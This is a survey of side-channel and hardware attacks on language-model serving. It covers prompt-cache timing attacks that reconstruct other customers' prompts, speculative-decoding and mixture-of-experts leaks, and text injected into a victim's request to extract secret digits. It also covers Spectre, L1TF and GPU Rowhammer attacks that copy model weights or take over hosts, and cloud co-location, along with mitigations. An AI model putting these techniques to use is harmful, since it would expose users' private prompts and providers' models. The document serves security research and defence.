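During prefill, a model computes KV cache entries for every token, and each entry depends only on that token and the ones before it. Two prompts with the same first 500 tokens therefore need identical entries for those tokens. Serving systems such as vLLM store the entries in blocks, typically of 16 tokens, and label each block with a hash, a short fingerprint of its contents:

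*h*<sub>*j*</sub> = *H*(*h*<sub>*j*−1</sub>, tokens in block *j*)

Each label includes the previous one, so if one block matches, everything before it matches too. *Governing the KV Cache* (2026) points out that the label contains nothing about who sent the text. When a second customer's prompt begins the same way, the software finds the stored blocks and skips that part of the prefill.

Zheng, Han and colleagues (2024), in *InputSnatch*, give the prefill time as roughly proportional to

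*n* × (*n* − *k*)

where *n* is the number of tokens in the prompt and *k* the number already in the cache. An 800-token prompt with 400 tokens in the cache takes half as long as an entirely new one. One more matching block saves only another 2%, which is easy to lose in network noise.

To test a guess, an attacker sends it and times the first token of the answer. A fast response means someone has recently sent text with the same opening. Repeating the measurement does not help, because the attacker's own request has now put the guess in the cache. To reconstruct an unknown prompt, the attacker starts from a confirmed opening and tries continuations until one matches.

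### Reconstructing prompts in the laboratory

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *I Know What You Asked*, found that the order in which responses return is a clearer signal than the response time itself. SGLang, the serving system they attacked, moved requests with the longest match in the cache to the front of the queue. Their attack, PromptPeek, sends a group of dummy requests, then several candidate continuations, then more dummies. A correct candidate comes back between the two groups of dummies, while the wrong ones come back last. To choose candidates, the attacker runs a language model locally that suggests likely next tokens.

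The team tested the attack on a 13-billion-parameter model running on one GPU. The table shows the results for an attacker who knew nothing about the prompt in advance.

| Type of prompt | Recovered in full | Recovered in part | Average candidate requests per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed fill-in-the-blank templates | 56 of 180 | 102 of 180 | 4,843 |
| Role descriptions ("act as my personal shopper") | 120 of 153 | 33 of 153 | 1,502 |
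| Instructions | 899 of 1,000 | 101 of 1,000 | 2,183 |

The paper's headline success rate of 95% includes partial recoveries, and its request counts leave out the dummy requests. Each round in these tests had one candidate, but needed more than 16 dummies before it and more than 16 after it. If every round used new dummies, the actual number of requests would be more than 30 times higher.

When the attacker knew either the template or the user's input, over 90% of tokens took fewer than ten candidates to recover. Rare words took more. The token "Frank", from a question about the Frankish Kingdom, took 4,093 candidates without background knowledge and 24 with it. The most worrying case is a template that many customers share, because the attacker has to guess only the private details. For one health template, Wu and colleagues recovered a user's gender, age, weight and height with 60 candidate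 requests.

The attack became less effective with more than about 200 simulated users, whose requests filled the GPU's memory and pushed the victim's text out of the cache. The team did not test a public cloud, where the attacker's request might go to a different GPU from the victim's. The queue-jumping signal may also be less common now because, according to Sun and Xiao, SGLang and the other main serving systems now process requests in order of arrival by default.

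*InputSnatch* uses response times to guess what a victim entered in a medical consultation form, which has fields such as age, disease history and symptoms. The attacker knows the form's template. The team learned which answers tend to go together from records of real conversations between patients and doctors, then guessed one field at a time. They limited the attack to five minutes, 5,000 requests per minute and the space available in the cache.

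Under these limits, the best method for recovering the disease field got it exactly right in 62% of cases, with an average of 2,247 attempts. A different method was best at recovering the whole form, but it succeeded only 12.5% of the time, with an average of 1,086 attempts. The 62% may be slightly too high, because that method's average running time appears to be 348 seconds, longer than the five-minute limit.

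Zheng and colleagues also attacked a semantic cache, which returns a stored answer when a new question is close enough in meaning to an old one. A hit skips the language model, so the team could distinguish hits from misses perfectly. They found questions that matched the victim's in 43% to 100% of cases, depending on the area of law. A match reveals what someone asked about but not the exact words, and neither attack identifies the person who asked.

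### Which commercial services shared their caches

*Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 providers in September and October 2024. The researchers sent a 5,000-token prompt of random letters from one account, then sent a prompt with the same first 95% from a second account and timed the response. They compared 250 of these timings with 250 for entirely new prompts.

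The team detected caching at eight providers. Seven of them shared a cache between unrelated customers: Azure, Deep Infra, Fireworks, Lepton, OpenAI, Perplexity and Replicate. At OpenAI and Azure, the team found this sharing only in an embedding model, which turns text into lists of numbers for uses such as search. OpenAI's and Anthropic's chat models shared caches only within a customer's organisation, as the companies' documentation said. After the team reported the results, at least five providers made changes, such as ending sharing between organisations or correcting their documentation. OpenAI fixed its embedding model before the paper came out.

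The audit found that real services exposed whether another customer had sent a given text. Gu, Li and colleagues also tried to reconstruct unknown prompts but did not succeed. They could not reliably detect one additional token in the cache, and a single wrong token makes every later guess fail.

Cache timing also showed that OpenAI's embedding model processes text in only one direction, a detail the company had not published. The model responded faster when a prompt had the same opening as an earlier one, which meant it was reusing cached results for that opening. A model can do this only if each token's cached results do not depend on later text, which rules out the bidirectional design that some embedding models use.

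### Separate caches and their cost

The direct fix is to give each customer a separate cache. vLLM lets an operator add a salt, a value specific to one customer, to the first block's label, so two customers' labels never match even when their text does. Sun and Xiao report that commercial services now limit caches to an organisation, workspace or account, and that Fireworks and vLLM cite timing attacks as the reason.

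This protects customers only if the provider can tell them apart. Some people buy access through a relay, a company that passes its customers' requests on to a provider. *KeyPooling* (2026) shows that the provider may then treat every request as coming from one customer, so the relay's customers share a cache again. According to Promptfoo's summary of the paper, the researchers observed cache reuse between customers in five configurations they had deliberately set up to pool identities. Sun and Xiao say they and others have also seen relays merge identities in production.

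Researchers disagree about how much separate caches slow a service down. Gu, Li and colleagues expected most of the speed-up from caching to remain, because different people seldom send prompts with the same long opening. *CachePrune* (2026) says that separation removes most of the speed-up. *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that a system that shared only non-sensitive text handled up to 2.66 times as many requests as systems with stricter isolation. These last two papers propose alternatives to full separation. A customer's own repeated text still gets the full speed-up, so the slowdown probably depends on how many customers use the same long template.

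A provider could also keep a shared cache but delay each hit until it looks like a miss. Sun and Xiao show that this fails because when the server skips part of one request, every request waiting behind it starts earlier. On an idle server, a match of 1,024 tokens made all 16 requests behind it finish 68 to 69 milliseconds sooner. An attacker can therefore surround a guess with their own requests and time those instead, which works however well the provider disguises the response to the guess.

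The researchers tested the attack on one GPU while replaying traffic recorded from Microsoft's Azure cloud. They measured its advantage, which is the rate at which it classifies text as cached when the text is in the cache minus the rate when it isn't. With the server at up to half its capacity, their final design had an advantage of at least 0.98 from a single guess for texts of 256 tokens or more. At three-quarters of capacity, the advantage ranged from 0.66 to 0.98, mainly because the server had sometimes already discarded the victim's text. With four servers at half capacity and a 1,024-token text, the advantage fell to 0.60.

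In a more realistic test, a victim put questions to a system that looked up passages from Wikipedia. The attacker knew when the victim asked and had to identify which of four passages the system had retrieved first. The attacker was right 85% of the time at half capacity, compared with 25% for guessing.

Testing each guess takes 20 to 176 requests, and the attack can only confirm text that the attacker already has in mind. Someone who tests thousands of unlikely guesses will get false alarms. If one guess in 1,000 is in the cache, the measurements show only that at least 14% of positive results are correct.

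Random delays can hide the signal, but they have to be long. To bring the advantage down to 0.1 on an idle server, Sun and Xiao needed average delays of 0.15 to 4.9 seconds per response. *Mirage* (2026) proposes disturbing the timing only when the server detects probing, which would spare most customers the delay. However, an attacker may be able to avoid detection by imitating a customer who legitimately sends long documents in batches.

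Sun and Xiao also prove that any speed-up customers can see from text that others have sent leaks information about that text. A provider that wants no leakage can still save computing time by sharing a cache, but it cannot use the saving to give customers faster answers.

### Speed-ups that depend on the text

In speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens and a large model checks them all in one pass. The large model keeps the draft up to the first token it disagrees with and supplies the next token itself. If it accepts each drafted token with probability *a*, independently of the others, a round with *k* drafted tokens produces on average

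(1 − *a*<sup>*k*+1</sup>) / (1 − *a*)

tokens. With five drafted tokens, that is about 4.7 tokens per round when *a* is 0.9 and 2.0 when it is 0.5. Predictable text therefore arrives more than twice as fast as difficult text, whatever hardware the provider uses.

In *Remote Timing Attacks on Efficient Language Model Inference*, Carlini and Nasr (2024) used these differences to infer what people were discussing. Their attacker watches the victim's encrypted connection, for example from an internet provider or a shared wireless network. An ordinary customer elsewhere could not do this, because the attack relies on the timing of the victim's own response.

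Against open-source systems, the attack distinguished medical conversations from programming conversations with 89.5% to 99.8% accuracy after ten messages. On the ChatGPT website, it made the same distinction from a single response with 79% accuracy for GPT-4 and 82% for GPT-4o. It also identified the right language out of ten about half the time. The website tests used packet sizes as well as timing, and the attacker always knew the short list of possible answers. The signal can disappear when a provider changes its system. An attack prepared for GPT-3.5 was no better than random guessing after about a month.

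A stronger version of the attack recovers secret numbers from a prompt, but the attacker must be able to add text to the victim's request, as a malicious app could. The attacker adds a question about the secret number's first digit, worded so awkwardly that the small model always drafts "no". If the right answer is yes, the large model rejects the draft and the next token arrives late. On an open-source system, the attack with the best wording was 97.2% accurate at telling whether a guessed digit was right.

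Turning off speculative decoding would remove this signal, but the technique can double a model's speed. Carlini and Nasr suggest sending tokens at a fixed rate instead, with empty messages when no token is ready. At one message every 80 milliseconds, this adds less than 10% to network traffic and delays each token by 4 to 13 milliseconds. These overheads are small, but an observer could still see how long the whole answer takes.

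Some attacks need no timing differences inside the model. *Whisper Leak* (2025) infers the topic of a prompt from the sizes and timing of encrypted packets, even when the provider sends several tokens together. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) notes that the attack covered 28 models, and that an earlier one used packet sizes to reconstruct 27% of responses. This is a network side channel rather than a hardware one. The attacker and the victim share no processor or cache, so moving the victim to a private server would not by itself prevent the attack.

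### Requests that compete for the same experts

Mixture-of-experts models can leak between customers through the answers themselves. In a design called expert-choice routing, each sub-network, or expert, chooses which tokens to process from a whole batch of requests. The number it can take is

*K* = *B* × *L* × *γ* / *N*

where *B* is the number of requests in the batch, *L* their length in tokens, *N* the number of experts and *γ* a setting for spare capacity. With 32 requests of 40 tokens, eight experts and *γ* = 1, each expert takes 160 tokens. Tokens that no expert chooses skip that step, so one customer's text can change the answer to another's.

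In *Stealing User Prompts from Mixture of Experts*, Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) used this competition to test guesses about a victim's prompt. The attacker fills an expert's list until one place remains, then submits a guess at the victim's next token. If the guess is right, the two tokens have equal priority and their order in the batch decides which gets the place. The attacker runs the batch twice, reversing the order the second time, and checks whether the output changes as expected.

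The attack recovered 996 of 1,000 common English words, using up to about 100 queries per character on average. The conditions were extremely favourable to the attacker. The team used only the first two layers of the Mixtral model, switched it to expert-choice routing and rounded some of its numbers to make ties more likely. The attacker had a copy of the model and could repeatedly place requests in the same batch as the victim's and control their order.

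The attacker also has to work out which experts processed each token. With *D* layers of *N* experts each, there are 2<sup>*DN*</sup> possible combinations, which is 65,536 for two layers of eight experts but 2<sup>256</sup> for Mixtral's full 32 layers. Yona and colleagues call the attack infeasible against real systems at present.

Yona and colleagues recommend stopping the leak between requests by preventing one customer's tokens from affecting how the model routes another's. A provider could do this by giving each customer a separate batch, but small batches leave much of a GPU idle. They also suggest randomising the order of requests or the experts' capacity, which would probably cost the provider less, but they did not measure either fix.

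## Which hardware flaws expose memory contents directly?

In 2018, Hong and colleagues pointed out that obtaining a network's weights would amount to reading arbitrary parts of the victim's memory. The timing attacks on shared processors and GPUs do not allow this, but some hardware flaws do, at least in part. An attacker who can read another tenant's memory can copy weights as easily as any other data, so the main limits are how fast the flaw leaks data and which memory it exposes.

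### Data on an abandoned path

When a program has to pass a check before it reads some data, the processor saves time by predicting the outcome and continuing without waiting. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the results. This discarded work, called transient execution, leaves a trace because any data the processor fetched stays in the cache.

Spectre attacks, which researchers first disclosed in 2018, use a processor's wrong predictions to reveal secrets in memory. Suppose a program has a list of 10 numbers and rejects requests for anything past the tenth. An attacker requests item 500. The processor wrongly predicts that the request will pass, reads whatever is stored where item 500 would be, and uses that secret value to choose which piece of memory to fetch next. The program then rejects the request, but the attacker can work out the secret by timing reads to find out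 which piece the processor fetched.

L1 Terminal Fault (L1TF), another flaw from 2018, affects older Intel processors. When a virtual machine attempts an invalid memory access, an affected processor works with any matching data in its first-level cache, the smallest and fastest one, before blocking the access. It does not check whether the data belongs to that virtual machine. Intel corrected this in newer chips. On older ones, cloud providers empty the first-level cache at certain points before a virtual machine runs and avoid running two customers on the same core at once.

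These measures left a gap, because the hypervisor, the software that runs the virtual machines, still shares cores with every customer. Hertogh, Quakkelaar and colleagues exploited this in *Rain* with an attack called L1TF Reloaded. They found hypervisor code that contains half of the Spectre pattern. It can fetch data from beyond the end of a list, but does nothing afterwards that would reveal that data. Such code is common, and developers had considered it harmless by itself. The attacker uses it to bring another customer's data into the first-level cache, then reads it from there through L1TF.

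The researchers rented machines from Google and Amazon through ordinary accounts. On Google's cloud, 25 of 28 runs recovered the private key of a web server in a different virtual machine, in 14.2 hours on average. Most of that time was spent locating the data, and copying the key took about half an hour. Heavy memory, disk and network activity from other virtual machines made no significant difference. To protect other customers, the team reserved whole machines and attacked only their own virtual machines. Google and Amazon confirmed that their shared machines use the same hardware and software, so the attack should also work on those if the attacker's virtual machine runs on the same physical machine as the victim's.

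On Amazon's cloud, the attack read only non-sensitive data about the host. Amazon's hypervisor keeps customers' memory out of its own address space, so it cannot fetch that memory by mistake. Google paid the researchers $151,515, SecurityWeek reported. Both companies installed a Linux patch that removes the exploited code, and Google added a broader protection of its own. Similar code may remain elsewhere, since Google had searched its hypervisor for such patterns in 2020 and missed this one.

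VMScape, which researchers at ETH Zurich published in 2025, is a Spectre attack in which a malicious virtual machine influences the predictions that the processor later makes for the host's software. Linux Adictos' *VMScape Spectre-BTI* lists AMD's Zen 1 to Zen 5 processors and Intel's Coffee Lake as affected, and gives a leak rate of 32 bytes per second. According to OODA Loop's *VMScape*, the researchers extracted a disk encryption key in about 18 minutes. Their proof of concept targeted KVM with QEMU, open-source software for running virtual machines, which Linux Journal's *VMScape* notes was in its default configuration. It read the host's memory rather than a neighbouring virtual machine's.

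Intel said in its security announcement *VMSCAPE* (2025) that existing protections could stop the attack and that its engineers were working with Linux developers to apply them. The fix clears the processor's record of past predictions before the host's software resumes, and typically slows the machine by about 1%.

Neither L1TF Reloaded nor VMScape is fast enough to copy a large model. One gigabyte would take about 32 years at L1TF Reloaded's rate of roughly one byte per second, and about a year at VMScape's. Both also read the server's main memory, while the weights of a model in use are usually in the GPU's memory. The attacks could still expose weights indirectly, because a password or encryption key is short enough to steal and might open the storage where a company keeps its model files. Prompts are also short enough to steal. At one byte per second, 800 bytes of text (roughly 200 tokens)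 would take 13 minutes once the attacker had located it.

### Leftover data in GPUs

A GPU program keeps the numbers it is working on in registers and in local memory, a small, fast store that a group of threads can share. When the program finishes, another program may get the same registers and local memory. If nothing clears them in between, the second program can read what the first one left behind.

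Sorensen and Khlaaf exploited local memory in *LeftoverLocals* (2024). They found the flaw in GPUs from AMD, Apple and Qualcomm, but not in the NVIDIA or Imagination GPUs they tested. Google confirmed that some other Imagination GPUs were affected. On an AMD desktop card, a single query to a language model with 7 billion weights leaked about 181 megabytes, enough to reconstruct the answer. The attacker has to know which model the victim is using. With a copy of that model, the attacker can rerun its last layer on the leaked inputs and get the same words.

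Apple corrected the flaw in its M3 and A17 chips, but at the time of publication some older devices, including an M2 laptop, were still vulnerable. Qualcomm and Imagination issued patches, and AMD announced an optional driver mode that would clear local memory between programs.

Registers can leak in the same way. In *Whispering Pixels*, Pustelnik, Sass and Seifert (2024) found uncleared registers in GPUs from Apple, NVIDIA and Qualcomm, and used them to leak intermediate results from image classifiers and reconstruct the output of language models. The attacker again needs a copy of the victim's model, and has to run a specially modified program on the same part of the GPU right after the victim's program runs.

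On Apple's and Qualcomm's GPUs, the registers kept whatever the earlier program had left in them. The leak was much narrower on NVIDIA's GPUs, where the team could recover only values the earlier program had just written to memory, and only from half of each group of threads. The direct fix is to clear registers before another program can use them, which takes a little time whenever the GPU switches programs.

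Pustelnik and colleagues note that Google's Kubernetes service allows up to 48 tenants to share one GPU, so leftover data could be a risk in a cloud as well as on a phone. A tenant with a whole GPU is exposed to this kind of leak only if the provider reassigns the GPU to a new customer without clearing it.

### Corrupting weights and inferring them

Main memory and GPU memory store each bit as an electrical charge in a cell. The charge drains away, so the memory chip refreshes every row of cells at regular intervals (every 32 milliseconds in GDDR6, a common type of GPU memory). Each time the chip opens a row to read or write it, the neighbouring rows lose a little extra charge. In a Rowhammer attack, a program opens rows so often between refreshes that a bit in a neighbouring row flips, even though the program has no permission to access that row.

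Flipping a single bit can ruin a neural network if it is the right bit. Computers commonly store a weight as a fraction and an exponent, as in scientific notation. In the standard 32-bit format, flipping the top bit of the exponent turns a weight of 0.5 into about 1.7 × 10³⁸, which outweighs everything else in the calculation.

In *Terminal Brain Damage* (2019), Hong, Frigo and colleagues found that a single bit flip could reduce a network's accuracy by around 90%. The team's project page, the University of Maryland's *Practical Hardware Attacks on Deep Learning*, reports that for 40% to 50% of a network's weights, one flip could reduce accuracy by more than 10%. An attacker therefore hardly needs to target specific weights. Lee and colleagues reported other attacks that used 10 to 20 well-chosen flips, probably because the weights were stored in a different number format. Weights stored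 as 8-bit whole numbers have no exponent, so one flip can change them only by a limited amount.

Rowhammer can also reveal weights. Whether a memory cell flips depends partly on the bits stored beside it, so an attacker can hammer memory next to the victim's and infer the victim's bits from flips in the attacker's own data. Rakin and colleagues used this in their 2022 DeepSteal attack to recover some of the bits of an image classifier's weights from main memory. They then trained a substitute network whose weights had to agree with the stolen bits. The substitute was more than 90% accurate on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small images, though some of that accuracy would have come from the training rather than the stolen bits.

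*GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) reports that bit flips in GPU memory also depend on the surrounding data. It suggests that this might leak a neighbour's data but leaves the idea for future work. Researchers have found a much faster way to read GPU memory.

### Reading a neighbour's GPU memory

GPU memory is harder to hammer than main memory. According to *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025), a GPU can take up to four times as long as a CPU to reach its memory, and the memory often refreshes sooner. The paper describes the first successful attack, which flipped bits in an RTX A6000, a GDDR6 workstation card that some cloud providers also rent out. One flip reduced an image classifier's accuracy from 80% to 0.1%.

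The next attack used bit flips to take control of the GPU's page tables, which map each program's virtual addresses to physical memory. NVIDIA's GPUs keep these tables in ordinary GPU memory, where Rowhammer can reach them. A single flip in a table entry makes it point to a different piece of memory. In *GPUBreach*, Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) corrupted an entry so that it pointed to another of the attacker's own page tables. The attacker could then rewrite that table and gain access to all the memory on the GPU, including other tenants' data.

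This is fast enough to copy a language model's weights. The team copied about 16 gigabytes of weights in around 1.5 minutes, or nearly 180 megabytes per second. They tested 7- and 8-billion-weight models from four families and used simple statistics to work out which public model a customised one came from. The margin was sometimes small. Mistral models scored about 1 (a perfect match) against Mistral's own reference and 0.94 against Llama 2's. The team did not rebuild a working model from the copied data, but an attacker who had all the weights and recognised the public model they came from would know most of what is needed to do so.

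The attacker could also change the victim's programs. The team reduced the accuracy of five image classifiers to about 0.1% by altering one instruction in NVIDIA's math library. The weights stayed the same, so checking only the weights would not reveal the change.

Researchers used the GPU's access to the server's main memory to take over the whole machine. Two other attacks from spring 2026, GDDRHammer and GeForge, did so by redirecting page-table entries to main memory. Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026) notes that both required the IOMMU, the unit that limits which main memory a GPU can access, to be disabled. GPUBreach worked even with the IOMMU on. The unit has to let the GPU write to some memory that NVIDIA's driver uses, and the driver used the data there without checking it. By planting false data, the attacker gained full control of the operating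 system.

In these experiments, the attacker and the victim took turns on one A6000 with error correction switched off. The team found two cloud providers that rented out A6000 or A4000 cards with error correction off by default. The team does not know whether the attack works between MIG instances. It does not work between time-sliced virtual GPUs, which lack a memory feature it needs.

### Getting past error correction

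An error-correcting code (ECC) stores extra bits alongside the data so that the hardware can find and repair errors. On the A6000, one extra byte protects each 16 bytes of data. The code can repair one flipped bit and detect two, but cannot reliably detect three. Earlier GPU attacks flipped so few bits that two almost never fell in the same 16 bytes. The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (2026) recounts that in July 2025, NVIDIA cited research showing that ECC "mitigates the Rowhammer problem".

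GPUThor greatly increased the number of bit flips. Memory chips track heavily used rows and refresh their neighbours early, so attackers also open decoy rows to evade this defence. Earlier attacks on GPUs opened the decoys as often as the rows beside the target. Lin and colleagues spent more of the time on the rows beside the target while still evading the defence. With ECC off, their attack produced about 114,000 flips per gigabyte on the A6000, compared with 16 in GPUHammer. On the more vulnerable A5000, it produced about 378,000, not far below the 550,000 that a leading attack achieved on processors' main memory.

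The researchers then switched on ECC and hammered four banks (separate sections of memory) on an A6000. They caused 94 errors that the hardware detected but could not repair, and one that it missed.

An attacker could use even the detected errors, because NVIDIA's driver takes about 10 milliseconds to stop the programs on the GPU after such an error, and a program can use a corrupted page-table entry in that time. The error that the hardware missed had three flipped bits. The error-correcting code treated them as a single flip, changed a fourth bit that had been correct, and let the program continue. The researchers used this error to take full control of the host with both ECC and the IOMMU on, which they could do with the detected errors only when the IOMMU was off.

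The evidence that an attacker can defeat both protections together therefore rests on one suitable error on one card. The researchers took about four days to find the right cells, then less than two minutes to gain access to memory. Weak cells differ from card to card, so the attacker has to keep using the same physical card. For the ECC experiment, the researchers assumed a single tenant running untrusted code, not two customers sharing the card. Control of the host would still expose any other customer on the machine.

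The GPUThor paper demonstrates the takeover with ECC on only for the A6000. The other three vulnerable cards were in a cloud whose provider did not let customers turn ECC on. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* (2026) overstates this result by reporting that the takeover worked with ECC on for all four models.

Crashing the GPU is much easier than taking it over. With ECC on, the A6000 had an error that ECC could not correct about once an hour, and each error stopped every program on the card until it was reset. Lin and colleagues estimate that an attacker could use these errors to keep a cloud server out of service for about 5.5 hours a day.

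In August 2026, NVIDIA published new guidance that recommends using ECC and the IOMMU together, monitoring memory errors and restricting untrusted programs, according to The Next Web. The researchers also advise providers not to share a GPU between customers. According to a notice from OSG (2026), a research computing consortium, GPUThor has no entry in the standard public catalogue of vulnerabilities because Rowhammer is a general weakness of memory chips rather than one specific to NVIDIA.

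### Which GPUs are vulnerable

The table shows where Lin and colleagues tried GPUThor. HBM, or high-bandwidth memory, is the type that NVIDIA uses in its largest data-centre GPUs.

| Memory | GPUs | Data-centre models among them | Bit flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDDR6 | RTX A4000, A4500, A5000, A6000 | None | Yes, on all four |
| GDDR6 | RTX 3080 Mobile, A10, L4, L40, RTX Ada workstation cards | A10, L4, L40 | None found |
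| GDDR6X | RTX 4090 | None | None found |
| HBM2 | A30 | A30 | None found |

GPUHammer had also produced no flips on an A100, a data-centre GPU with HBM. These results are encouraging for commercial AI services, but they don't prove the cards are immune. The additional GPUThor tests covered only one gigabyte of memory on each card and used patterns the team had developed for the four vulnerable models. The A10 belongs to the same chip generation as the A6000, so its memory may have a different defence that requires a different pattern.

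The A100's error correction is as strong as the A6000's, so Lin and colleagues argue that a triple flip would still give an attacker control. That depends on someone first producing flips on an A100. ITdaily's *Nvidia GPUs Vulnerable to Bitflip Attack; Enabling ECC Helps* lists the A100, H100 and B200 as "vulnerable", but the list comes from NVIDIA's advice about where to enable ECC and is not evidence of flips.

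The GPUThor tests did not include HBM3, HBM3e or GDDR7, the memory in most of NVIDIA's recent data-centre GPUs. These memory chips have extra built-in error correction, which would repair some bit flips before the data reaches the GPU. Attackers have overcome similar correction in DDR5, a current type of main memory, by causing several flips at once.

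## How realistic are these attacks in a commercial cloud?

Hong and colleagues called hardware side channels "a practical attack vector against MLaaS" in 2020, after testing their attack on a single computer. In a commercial cloud, the attacker would first have to run a program on the victim's server and share some hardware with the victim. The attacker would then have to separate the victim's signal from those of other customers, and know enough about the victim's software to interpret that signal.

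### Getting onto the victim's server

Ristenpart, Tromer and colleagues (2009), in *Hey, You, Get Off of My Cloud*, studied how an attacker could get onto the same server as a target on Amazon's EC2, which rents out virtual machines. They found that a machine's internal network address revealed its type and its zone within the data centre. An attacker could look up a target's address, then launch machines of the same type in the same zone until one shared the target's server. In some scenarios, this gave a 40% chance of success for a few dollars. The attacks the team ran from a shared server revealed only coarse information, such as when a neighbour was busy.

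Cloud companies later put customers on separate virtual networks, which ended this use of addresses. But *A Placement Vulnerability Study in Multi-tenant Public Clouds* (2015) found that customers could still detect a neighbour from slowdowns in shared hardware. It called getting onto the same server at Amazon, Google and Microsoft "surprisingly simple and cheap".

Recent studies concern serverless computing, in which customers upload small programs and the provider decides where to run them. In *Everywhere All at Once*, Zhao, Morrison and colleagues (2024) tested Google Cloud Run, using their own accounts as attacker and victims. They identified servers by boot time, which can be calculated from a processor counter that starts at zero when the machine boots. Dividing the count by the counter's frequency gives the time since booting. If two programs get the same boot time, they are probably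 on the same server.

The team tried to reach two victim accounts in each of three data centres. In four of the six cases, launching 4,800 attacking programs failed to reach the victim at all. Google tends to keep each account's programs on a preferred group of servers, and the attacker's group was often different from the victim's. But Google spreads an account's programs more widely when demand surges, so the team created surges and reached at least one copy of the victim's program every time. On average they reached between 61% and 100% of the copies, and each attack cost $23 to $27.

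Shao, Nazari and colleagues (2025), in *Bit of a Close Talker*, also placed programs from different accounts on the same server in Microsoft's Azure Functions, using only an ordinary customer's access. They did not extract any data.

It is much easier to reach any one copy of a service than a particular copy. In the largest data centre that Zhao and colleagues studied, the attacker occupied about 53% of the servers. If a victim runs *n* copies on separate, randomly chosen servers, the chance of reaching at least one is roughly

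1 − (1 − 0.53)<sup>*n*</sup>

which is 53% for one copy and 98% for five. Someone trying to learn a model's architecture can use any copy, because they are all the same. Someone who wants a particular person's prompt has to be beside the copy that processes it.

These studies used CPUs, and the costs would be different for GPUs. Each Cloud Run attack involved 28,800 launches at less than a tenth of a cent each. If launching a GPU program cost $1, the same attack would cost $28,800, and the provider might not have enough free GPUs. But an attacker has fewer servers to search at a small provider. Zhang and colleagues got three of their own accounts onto one A100 at Puzl Cloud, but other GPU studies mostly assume that the attacker already shares hardware with the victim. *NVBleed*, for example, cites the Cloud Run research as its evidence that an attacker could share a victim's GPU server.

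### What customers share

Whether an attack is possible at all depends on what the customer rents.

| What the customer rents | Examples | Who else may use the hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Part of a GPU | Puzl Cloud's A100s, Azure's divided A10s | Other customers, on the same GPU |
| A cluster whose programs share GPUs | Google's Kubernetes service | Usually only programs that the same customer has allowed in |
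| One whole GPU | Single-H100 machines from Amazon and Microsoft | Possibly other customers, on the same server |
| A whole GPU server | Eight-H100 machines from Amazon and Microsoft | Nobody else on the server, though other customers share the network |
| Access to a hosted model | OpenAI's and Anthropic's paid services | Other customers' requests, on the same GPUs |

Google's service allows up to 48 tenants on one GPU, but they are normally a single customer's own users or programs, because the customer who creates the cluster decides whether to share its GPUs. This reduces the risk, though the tenants may still distrust one another if the customer is, say, a company that runs code for its own clients.

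The most valuable models are usually on servers not shared with other customers. *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* (Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt, 2026), a report from the research firm SemiAnalysis, says that leading AI laboratories rent "bare metal" clusters, in which they control whole physical servers. It also says that most neoclouds, the newer companies that specialise in renting out GPUs, give each customer dedicated servers. The attacks on time slicing and MIG therefore mainly threaten customers whose models are small enough to fit on part of a GPU.

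People who use a hosted model may not know how its operator rents hardware. Nanos and colleagues found that a well-known seller of access to open models ran on a cluster it shared with other tenants, whom the seller's users had not chosen and could not see.

An attacker who measures response times does not need to get placed on the victim's machine, because the provider already runs different customers' requests on the same machines. This kind of leak also has the best evidence from commercial AI services. In 2024, Gu, Li and colleagues found seven providers that shared a prompt cache between unrelated customers, and several fixed the problem after hearing about it.

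### Picking out the signal in a busy cloud

The 2020 attack relied on Flush+Reload, which requires the attacker and victim to share memory. Clouds no longer merge identical memory pages belonging to different customers, so Zhao, Fletcher and colleagues consider Flush+Reload unusable there (*Last-Level Cache Side-Channel Attacks Are Feasible in the Modern Public Cloud*, 2024). This seriously weakens the 2020 claim that the attack is practical. The technique might still work at a provider that separates customers only by containers, since containers on one server can share files.

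Providers also generally prevent different customers from using the same processor core at the same time. Where they do, one customer cannot attack another using the method by Weiss and colleagues, which targets the table that turns token numbers into text.

Prime+Probe on the last-level cache needs neither shared memory nor a shared core. Zhao and colleagues tried it on Cloud Run, where other customers' activity made existing preparation methods 10 to 24 times slower than on a quiet machine. Preparing to monitor all 57,344 cache sets would have taken at least 14.6 hours, but a serverless program may stay on one server for only a few minutes. The team developed a method that took 2.4 minutes. An attacker who knows where the relevant code lies within a memory page needs to prepare only 896 sets, which takes even less time.

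The researchers chose to attack signing software with a known weakness. It used ECDSA, a common digital signature method. Each signature uses a secret random number, and anyone who learns enough of its bits can work out the private key. After reaching the victim's server, the attack took about 19 seconds on average and recovered a median of 81% of the bits.

According to Zhao and colleagues, an Amazon security document had dismissed attacks of this kind as impractical. The Cloud Run experiment is strong evidence that noise alone does not make them impractical. It is weaker evidence about attacks on neural networks, because an attacker has to tell many operations apart to recover a network's architecture. However, a service repeats the same operations for every request, so the attacker has many chances to observe them. Nobody appears to have published a cache attack that recovers the architecture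 of another customer's neural network in a working commercial cloud.

A second attack on a production service became public in August 2026. Researchers used a Spectre attack on Cloudflare Workers, another serverless platform, to steal a login token from a neighbouring program at up to 12 bits per second, according to The Hacker News' *Side-Channel Attack* page. At that rate, which was 360 times faster than a 2021 attack, stealing a 200-character token would take a little over two minutes. The researchers controlled both programs, and Cloudflare said it had already mitigated the attack.

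### Knowing enough about the victim

The attacks on AI workloads depend on conditions that a commercial service may not meet.

| What the attacker needs | Attack | What happens otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| A model on the attacker's list | Kim and colleagues; Nazaraliyev and colleagues | The classifier can only choose a wrong name from its list of 20 |
| The same number of other programs as in preparation | Kim and colleagues | The score falls from about 86% to 68% on average |
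| One request at a time | Song and colleagues | With two at once, the attacker sees two periods of activity instead of 60 requests |
| Busy main memory | Song and colleagues | The attack detects nothing unless the attacker creates the load |
| A view of the model starting up | Nazaraliyev and colleagues | The pattern used to recognise the model is missing |

Public models make the first condition easier to meet, because an attacker can download them and record how each one behaves. The attacker still has to match the victim's number format, serving software and GPU, because each can change the timing. A company that trains its own model with an unpublished architecture is harder to attack this way, but a successful attack would do it more harm.

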